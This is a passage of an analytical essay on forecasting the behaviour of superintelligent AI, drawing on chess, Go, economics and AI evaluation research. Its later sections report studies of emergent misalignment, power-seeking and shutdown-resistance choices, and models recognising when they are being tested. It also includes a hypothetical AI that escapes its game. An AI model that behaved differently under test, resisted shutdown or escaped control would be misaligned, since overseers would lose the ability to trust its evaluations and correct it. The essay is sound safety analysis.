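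In Sanders's own example, where the handicap is a queen with nothing in return, a grandmaster should still come out ahead, but by much less than Sanders predicted. According to an estimate in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a thread on a computer chess forum, a player needs a rating of about 2,350 to break even in games of three to five minutes. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then score about 70%, whereas Sanders's figures imply 99.7%. By the same estimate, only a player of Nakamura's strength could break even in one-minute games, and Nakamura drew his match. Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, lost three games out of four at queen odds with three minutes for each player.

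Sanders did not specify a time limit, and his claim looks much better with more time. Kaufman, who was 78 in December 2025, generally lost at queen odds in blitz games but generally won when he had longer to think. Benjamin, aged 60, won his match at knight odds with an hour for each player. VnExpress, in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, reports that he won the first two games by keeping the position closed and the pawns symmetrical, a type of position that chess programs have long handled badly. Later he protected his lead by taking draws, even when he was ahead in the game.

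Even with a large material advantage and plenty of time to think, strong human players can still lose to a chess program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 long games in which Leela started without a rook against players from strong club level to international master, the rank below grandmaster. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once, yet it won 18 games and lost 5. Kaufman later measured how closely each player's moves matched a strong program's recommendations, using a standard score out of 100, and found that nobody who scored below 97 had won.

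Sanders was right that superhuman skill cannot overcome every disadvantage, but people badly underestimated how large a disadvantage it can overcome. According to Leela Chess Zero, nobody, including the volunteers, imagined at the start that their program would beat grandmasters by large margins at rook odds in rapid games. To predict who will win a contest with a smarter agent, we therefore need to know what each side starts with, how much time it has, and how much each advantage is worth. In chess, people learned how much each advantage is worth only by playing a very large number of games.

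### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The Elo formula also assumes that a single number describes how good a player is. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could beat it.

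In the attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human players can learn the attack, and in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

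The group then tested three defences, and reported the results in 2024. In each case they trained a new attacker against the improved program:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The new attacker won 91% of its games.
- The researchers trained attacker and defender against each other for several rounds. A fresh attacker won 81%.
- They replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type. The attacker still won 78%.

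The defences often stopped attacks the researchers already knew about, but none stopped an opponent that was free to look for new attacks.

KataGo's rating was accurate for opponents who tried to play good Go, because those were the opponents it had met. The rating was not a reliable guide to games against an opponent who had studied KataGo itself, and anyone who had used it to bet on KataGo in those games would have lost nearly every time. Whether a system will win therefore depends on who its opponent is and how they prepared, as well as on how good the system is on average.

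This is partly reassuring for people who worry about superintelligence, because a system that appears unbeatable may have a weakness that much weaker opponents can exploit. But the researchers found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of practice games against it, and it never changed its play in response. A more general system might detect that it kept losing in the same way, or might not let anyone practise against it. Such weaknesses also make AI systems less dependable when they work for us. A company that puts a superhuman program in charge of its computer security cannot assume that the program will stop the next attacker just because it has stopped every one so far.

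### From the board to the world

In chess, both players know the fixed rules, see the whole board, and agree on what counts as winning. Real-world situations often lack these features. An AI negotiating a contract cannot see what the other side is willing to pay, and the other side may walk away, sue, or offer a deal that leaves both better off.

Fixed rules also let a forecaster put bounds on what any player can do. Arbital points out that these bounds hold only within the game, because every game and every computer is part of the real world. It imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its circuits into a radio transmitter, reaches the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but it shows why a smarter agent's methods are harder to foresee in the real world, where many more actions are possible. The agent may also be more likely to succeed there,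 because it has more options that its opponents have never considered.

Superhuman skill at politics or business may, however, be harder to acquire than superhuman skill at chess, because there are fewer chances to practise. The Leela volunteers started with a network that already played superb chess, and still needed at least 100,000 further games to train it for a new handicap. No one can fight a war or launch a company 100,000 times. An AI could practise in simulations, but only if they resembled the real thing closely enough. A forecaster would also have no past results from which to calculate a rating.

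The effect of speed may be easier to carry over from chess. In Jerusalem, Leela at rook odds performed about 600 Elo points worse than it had against top grandmasters in blitz, which the Leela Chess Zero project attributes to the extra time people had to think. Under the Elo formula, a 600-point drop lowers a player's expected score from 50% to about 3%. People have no time to think in a financial market that moves in milliseconds, but they can have years in a court case.

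## The view that known science applies to any intelligence

Every mind, including a superintelligence, needs somewhere to store information, takes time to think and uses energy. People who hold this view think greater intelligence helps an agent cope with these limits but does not remove them. Agents that cope well with the same limits should therefore resemble each other, even if they have nothing else in common.

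### Minsky's two arguments

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, made an early case that aliens would think in ways similar to ours. He thought this would let people talk to them, provided that the aliens wanted to cooperate, but he called his arguments for this "very weak".

Minsky named the first argument "economics". All problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, so they need efficient ways to represent their situation. Suppose an animal sees a scene with 50 features. Any of the 2^50 (about a quadrillion) combinations of these features might matter for what happens next. If the animal remembered only whole scenes, it would never see the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it instead divided scenes into objects, it could apply what it learned from one snake to the next. Minsky expected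 every intelligence to have symbols for objects, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into easier ones.

The second argument, "sparseness", is that some ideas are so much simpler than the alternatives that almost any search will find them first. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short table of rules, and examined the first few thousand. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in effect, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that a process similar but not identical to counting would need far more complicated rules.

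Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5, 7 and 9 must be even. Making the rest of arithmetic consistent with this only gives the old numbers new names. If she instead treats 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but they don't work for counting objects.

The case is strong for arithmetic and much weaker for everything else. Minsky only suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals also lack close alternatives. What counts as a simple program depends partly on how the rules are written, and he and Bobrow tried only one way of writing them. He accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. The argument might therefore lead us to expect aliens to have arithmetic, but not complex institutions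 such as elections.

### Star-sized computers and colonisation waves

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to a far larger mind, in a passage that Vinding quotes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Naam imagined a "Matrioshka Brain", a computer built from all the matter in a solar system. He argued that we could still describe it in four ways:

- Mathematics and physics give a limit on how much it could compute in the lifetime of its star.
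- The speed of light sets a minimum delay between one such computer and another.
- Game theory suggests that patterns of information inside it would compete, because its resources, however vast, are finite.
- Evolutionary theory describes how such competition tends to go, including the appearance of parasites and of partners that benefit each other.

We can predict some behaviour from the delay alone. If two of these computers surround stars four light years apart, neither can get an answer from the other in less than eight years, so they cannot make quick decisions together. A shortage of resources is not enough to establish Naam's claim about competition. The cells of a human body also share a limited supply of food, but they mostly cooperate, and the body destroys many of those that don't. The parts of a Matrioshka Brain might also cooperate if they all had the same goal.

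Naam also used the theory of computation to argue against the rapid takeoff that Vinge thought most likely. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, since √2 is about 1.4. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent again, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that later AIs would approach but never exceed twice the first AI's intelligence. But Naam based the square law on an analogy with approximate methods in chemistry, and nobody knows whether it holds for designing minds. He also assumes that each generation has the same amount of time and no extra hardware. An AI that worked for longer, or ran many copies of itself, could make larger gains.

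Bostrom used his forecast of a colonisation wave to reject Vinge's answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such an old and large universe. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. If Bostrom is right, even a very strange civilisation would spread, and we could hardly miss it. At half the speed of light, a wave would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. The lack of any sign of aliens could mean either that nobody nearby has ever built a superintelligence or that superintelligences do not spread.

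Bostrom also suspected that there might not be several competing agents, in which case his forecast from economic rationality would not apply.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson has worked out the most detailed forecast of this kind. Discussing his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he says we can use theory to study the future. He is replying to the many intellectuals who say that we can study the past because it left documents and buildings, whereas the future has left nothing.

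Hanson (1994) first described the scenario in *If Uploads Come First*. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain, model each small part of it, and run the whole model on a computer. The result, which he later called an "em", short for emulation, behaves like the original person. Nobody needs to understand how the brain produces this behaviour, just as a programmer can move software to a new type of computer without knowing how the software works.

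Anyone with an em's data and a spare computer can make another copy of it. Hanson considers an em who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer to have herself copied. The copy would keep her skills but not her job, her spouse or her possessions. She might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If legal fees are well above that level, the copy could borrow the money for its own computer and repay it from its earnings. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which pushes fees down. Ems who agree with this reasoning keep making copies until fees fall to the lowest level any of them will accept.

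Speaking to Gizmodo, Hanson broke the em's wage into three parts:

wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of trained copies) + incentive

The hardware cost covers renting and running a computer for one em. The incentive is the extra payment needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job.

For example, suppose that hardware costs $1 an hour, that training a lawyer costs $200,000, and that each copy of the trained lawyer can work for 20,000 hours. Training then adds $10 to the cost of each hour if there is one copy, and one cent if there are a thousand. If human lawyers charge $100 an hour, an em can charge $90 and make a large profit, but another em can then charge $80. Competition eventually lowers the fee to about $1.01 plus the incentive. Demand for legal work determines how many copies there will be, but not what they earn, so a forecaster can predict their fee without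 knowing what their clients want.

Economists call this result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The prediction has failed badly for people in recent centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Ems need no childhood or schooling, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories can make computers. In a passage quoted in an Econlib review, Hanson also argues that in an em economy, employers would hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now. Clients pay extra for a gifted lawyer today because there are few of them, but anyone could copy a gifted em as easily as an ordinary one, so most of that premium would disappear.

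Some details come from physics. In *The Age of Em*, ems that think a thousand times faster than people need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality. Light takes 0.0001 seconds to travel 15 kilometres and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to such an em. A longer delay would make conversation awkward.

The wage forecast depends on five assumptions, and the result changes if any of them is false:

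- Enough ems are willing to work for little. A few are sufficient, because they can fill every vacancy with copies of themselves. If no lawyer em would work for less than $50 an hour, fees would stop falling at $50.
- The ems compete. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their numbers so that they could charge more and recover the cost of training, much as software companies do. This works only until another family learns the same trade or somebody steals a copy.
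- No government effectively limits copying or pay. Hanson agreed that minimum wages could raise ems' pay. But software crosses borders easily, so clients might buy the work from a country without such a law.
- The supply of hardware can grow. If electricity or land runs short, hardware becomes expensive and the wage rises to cover it. The ems are no richer, because the extra money goes to whoever owns the scarce resource.
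- Copies are good substitutes for different workers. Hanson conceded that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades, where variety is valuable.

The forecast would therefore change little if most ems individually refused to make copies, but it could fail if a powerful enough government or cartel kept wages high.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts much of the book's other detail. Hanson often infers that ems will do something because humans typically do it, but employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life. He thinks this would reverse most of Hanson's picture of em society. The objection does not weaken the wage forecast, because humble workaholics would presumably accept low pay. Hanson's conclusions about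 wages depend far less on ems' personalities than his conclusions about their way of life do.

Hanson's 1994 paper also assumed that brain copies would come before human-level AI, whereas developers are building AI by training. But a trained model is software too, and competing owners can copy it until the price of its work is close to the cost of running it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to human workers. If companies can add AI workers faster than machines and buildings, each worker has less equipment and produces less, so wages fall. New technology could offset this for a time by making labour more productive. In the long run, Epoch AI expects progress to slow and land and energy to become the main constraints, so it considers it highly plausible that human wages will fall below subsistence.

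Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines that at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. People do the rest, and their wages rise as the machines improve. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall. Someone who looked only at the first period could wrongly predict that wages would keep rising.

### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified setting, Minsky's unproven claim that a capable mind must represent the world around it. The paper, from Google DeepMind, considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. It defines a world model as a good estimate of these probabilities.

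The agent receives a goal of up to *n* steps in order and must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least nine-tenths as often. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot has a button that sometimes opens a door. We could ask it to press the button 100 times and aim for the door to open either at most 70 times or more than 70 times. If the robot is competent, it will usually choose the more likely result. We then repeat the question with other numbers. If the robot changes its choice at about 80, we can infer that the button works about 80% of the time, without looking inside the robot.

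If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With a δ of 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error for an event that happens half the time is at most 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.75 points. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. An agent with 101-step goals could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible, or as more than five times as likely as it is.

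The researchers also found that an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities if it only ever has to get the next step right. So the theorem covers agents that pursue goals over many steps, but not everything that performs well.

In an experiment, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. They still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result does not require uniformly good agents, but the environment was tiny.

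The theorem is also a better basis for this view than the "good regulator" theorem, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used to argue that a controller must be about as complex as what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition, though we could learn nothing about its surroundings from it.

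The new proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to extend the result to cover incomplete information and randomness. The original proof shows that an agent's behaviour contains information about its environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

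It supports only part of what Minsky claimed about causes. Suppose a barometer falls whenever a storm is coming. In a world that never changes, an agent can pursue any goal by learning that the two go together. The agent needs to know what causes what only if the world changes, for example if somebody starts moving the barometer's needle by hand. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents which adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

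The researchers also choose the list of states in advance, so the proof does not show that two agents would divide the world into the same objects. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

### Whether different networks represent the world alike

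Researchers have studied this last question by comparing neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and usually gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. They checked whether networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text treated the same items as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

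Text models seem to have more in common with each other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matching pairs to learn from. That would be very hard if the two models organised language in unrelated ways.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, found that some scores of similarity between networks rise simply because the networks get larger. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure. Different networks still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

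These results are only meaningful if the chosen scores capture what matters about a representation. They also come from networks trained on human writing and on photographs that people chose to take. The networks may therefore be alike because their training data was similar, not because every mind must represent the world that way. Minsky's claim was about minds with separate origins, and no such mind is available to test.

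### The same means with different goals

Even if all capable minds had the same picture of the world, we would not know what they would do with it. Richens and colleagues explain that a planner works out an agent's behaviour from its goal and world model, while their own method works out the world model from the goal and behaviour. In their theorem, the agent pursues whatever goal it is given. Someone who knows only that a superintelligence has an accurate world model would therefore still need to know its goal to predict its behaviour.

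Shared constraints may let us predict a mind's methods and the structure of its knowledge while leaving its final goals open. For example, a lifeboat crew and a gang of smugglers crossing the same strait on the same night will both check the tide, carry enough fuel and keep away from the rocks. Someone with a good chart can predict all of this, but not where either crew will land or what they will do there.

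Competition can narrow the range of goals. In Hanson's economy, ems who like having copies and will accept a hard life leave more copies than ems who prefer leisure. If copies keep these values, most of the population will eventually have them, whatever the first ems wanted. A forecaster could then predict something about typical goals as well as methods. But goals narrow in this way only if many agents keep competing for a long time. A single dominant system, or a group that could enforce an agreement, might keep whatever goals it started with.

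Minsky saw a similar limit to his own argument, which he thought might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when minds still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. At later stages, we might not understand what they considered important. He hoped we could still communicate with whatever they used to keep track of time and space.

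## The view that behaviour depends on training and must be measured

A hospital that is about to give its patients a chatbot needs to know how often the chatbot will give dangerous advice. The facts that no chatbot can send signals faster than light and that every capable mind must represent its surroundings are little help, because both are equally true of a careful chatbot and a reckless one. People who hold the fourth view think we cannot use a principle that applies to every intelligent system to predict how two such systems will differ. They think the differences come from the data, the training and the way people use each system, so somebody has to measure them.

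The argument is strongest for systems that get their behaviour from training. A company can train one copy of a language model to refuse requests for help with hacking, and another copy to comply. The two copies have the same design, run on the same chips and contain almost the same information. Physics and the theory of computation therefore apply to both in the same way, even though they behave differently.

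### Why abstract superintelligence may be a poor guide

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They object to placing animals, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, because nobody has defined such a scale or measured anything on it. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In their view, AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and people get most of their power from tools. We differ little biologically from our distant ancestors, but our tools let us alter the climate. They argue that predicting an AI system's effects therefore requires knowing what people will let it control, which we can't work out from a theory of intelligence.

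They apply this to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do so. Suppose somebody sends a robot to a shop to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before anybody put it in charge of something important.

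Even someone who knew everything about a model could not predict all the effects of using it. A user who asks for a persuasive email may want to advertise shoes or steal passwords. The model cannot determine which, and the same text may serve either purpose.

In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's social effects are harder to foresee than its technical progress. Most observers did not expect AI companions to become so common, and many expected AI to seriously threaten elections, which it had not done by September 2025. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social predictions were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. They want researchers to get better at measuring the present, because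 people still disagree about observable facts such as how fast businesses are adopting AI.

This is a good case against predicting a system's behaviour from its intelligence alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on general principles. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and extra computing speed helps little. They reach this conclusion from the nature of the task, without measuring any particular system.

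They also want governments to adapt quickly to effects nobody can foresee, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Bostrom's reply to Crow and Sarewitz applies here too. A government can react quickly only to problems it is equipped to notice, so it still needs some idea of what to look for.

### A small change in training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the reply did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when asked questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

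The researchers then trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This copy showed almost none of the bad behaviour, so the effect depended on the context as well as the code. One plausible explanation is that the first copy learned to act like somebody who wants to harm the user, and carried this over to other subjects.

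Physics and game theory gave no reason to expect this result. Even someone who had guessed that bad behaviour might spread could not have calculated how often it would appear, or on which questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the spread is uneven. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task, hoping that a model could learn it equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example. They also recorded the model's internal activity on each test question before the narrow training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. The training tended to shift this activity in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain why the effect spreads.

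Researchers have therefore begun to predict an effect that at first surprised them, but they have done so by examining particular models. Measurement can also easily miss such an effect. A developer who tested the new model only on programming would have found only the insecure code.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

To predict a behaviour from measurements, a developer needs some way to extrapolate from the cases she has tested to those she has not. For common failures, she can assume that similar requests will fail at the same rate, but this does not work for rare failures. A system that fails once in 5,000 requests could easily pass a thousand tests, yet it would fail about 20,000 times in a hundred million requests.

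Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect test requests of the kind that users will send. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a language model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics.
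2. Measure how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and answers it once, the probability is 0.0001. A single test would almost certainly record a refusal.
3. Find the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
4. Turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to how rare they are among the test requests.
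5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The equation for the line is

log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

where 1/*n* is the proportion of requests that have at least that score, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the ten points.

For example, suppose that a developer tests 1,000 requests. The most dangerous request in every 100 has at least a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Making the pool ten times larger has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If the line stays straight, the number of zeros will halve again with each tenfold increase, so the most dangerous request in 10,000 would get a harmful answer one time in 100, and the most dangerous in 100,000 one time in 10. The developer can therefore predict a serious failure even though no request in her test was likely to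 cause one.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In large samples from many distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They support this choice with an analogy to how models improve with more training, but they do not prove it.

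They tested the method by forecasting from small samples and checking the forecasts against much larger ones. They also compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Error of their method | Error of the simpler method |
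|---|---|---|
| Chance that the most dangerous request succeeds | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen level of danger | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in total | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row matters because small risks add up. If 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time, compared with 72% across a wider range of sample sizes. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Errors this large are less alarming because most of the probabilities were tiny and the average error was under two percentage points. The method underestimated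 the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, they generated many answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

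They also applied the method to behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might give its chatbot, and asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, gain it power or prevent its shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test sample made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points. The advantage was therefore small in the case where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in more open situations.

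### Predicting success from ability profiles

Developers also want to know whether a system will succeed at a task it has not been tested on. Average scores are not much help with this. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but we cannot tell from that score whether it will solve a particular question, easy or hard.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Some cover logical reasoning, knowledge of various subjects and understanding of other people's minds. Others measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, because getting ten easy sums right is harder than getting one right. A language model then used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

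The researchers gave these questions to 15 language models and worked out the level each model could reach on each scale. Suppose a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail because its level on the second scale is too low. For more accurate forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical program to predict success from the ratings. It did better than programs that used the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

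A profile of this kind covers what a system can do, but not what it will do. Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for tendencies that affect safety.

### When use differs from the test

A forecast based on tests can fail if people use the system in ways the tests did not cover. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when requests change after release, and their forecasts extended at most about a thousandfold beyond their sample. Popular models answer billions of requests a day, and some users keep changing their requests until one works. KataGo's rating similarly stopped predicting its results once its opponents had studied it.

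Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that Epic, a hospital software company, built to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was a strong sign of sepsis in old records, but it could not help a doctor who had not yet noticed the problem. Similarly, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved very strangely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for so long.

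Better tests would have caught both failures, so neither is a reason to give up on measurement. But in each case, somebody first had to think to test the condition that mattered.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An inspector could measure such a car accurately in the laboratory and still learn little about how much it polluted on the road. Language models can also tell some tests from real use, although nobody programmed them to.

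Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe signs that several of its 2026 models suspected they were being tested. Researchers can look for these signs in a model's written reasoning or in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested it was treating the situation as a possible test. Written remarks about being tested were about 30% more common than for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

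The two methods can give different results. Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than the model before it, but Anthropic found that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, expects later models to tell the difference better and mention it less.

Later cards also report the problem:

- Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026): Anthropic found "concerning hints" that the model recognised tests and reasoned about how graders would mark its work, but thought that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.
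- Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026): the system card *Claude Fable 5* describes rates of test recognition as significant, and notes that the model does not always put it into words.
- Claude Sonnet 5 (2026): Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

How much this distorts a forecast depends on which tests a model recognises, and recognition isn't random. Mythos Preview's clearest written remarks about being tested came mainly from tests that contained hints of their purpose and from the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model learns that a misaligned AI has stolen it. A developer could miss almost all of the bad behaviour in such scenarios, where mistakes matter most. If the model instead recognised a random 29% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, the true failure rate would be about 1.4 times the measured one,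 which is a small error compared with those in forecasts of rare behaviour.

This weakens the paperclip robot argument, which assumes a system that behaves well in minor jobs will behave well in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some models already deceive people to some degree, but regard this as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals, as Anthropic did to get the 29% figure. The method is promising, but it relies on researchers interpreting the internal activity correctly.

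### Systems that nobody has built yet

Defenders of theory reply that measurements describe existing systems, whereas the question is about systems that nobody has built. To predict the next model's behaviour from the current model's, a forecaster has to assume that certain things will stay the same, and measuring the current model alone can't show that they will.

The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* applies this to the economy. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Narayanan partly agrees. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk from AI as Normal Technology, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor had already declined to look further ahead, comparing such an attempt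 to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

Measurements can help researchers predict behaviour a little way ahead. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before further training to predict the answers it would give afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit, so researchers can keep using them as models get stronger. But both methods need an existing model to examine, so they would be of little use in deciding whether to build a very different one.

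Theory also helps researchers choose what to measure. Jones and colleagues tested whether models would seek power or resist shutdown, two behaviours that theorists had warned about before anyone had built a language model capable of either.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor classing some dangers as "speculative" and giving them lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero, and they put catastrophe from misaligned AI in this category. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the question. But the astronomers could calculate the asteroid's position in 2032 only because they also knew the laws of motion. AI researchers can observe today's systems in great detail, but they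 have no comparably reliable law for predicting how the next generation will behave.

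## Whether humans stand to future AI as chimpanzees stand to humans

A chimpanzee in a forest reserve may recognise every ranger, but it has no idea that a parliament could vote to sell the forest. People who think superintelligence will be unpredictable often say that it will put us in the chimpanzee's position. We can write their comparison as an argument:

1. Chimpanzees cannot foresee what people will do.
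2. Future AI will exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees.
3. No mind can foresee the conduct of a mind that exceeds it by that much.
4. So we cannot foresee what future AI will do.

The argument works only if "foresee" means the same thing throughout. Chimpanzees cannot predict elections, but this does not show that people will be unable to predict anything about AI.

### What apes and insects predict about people

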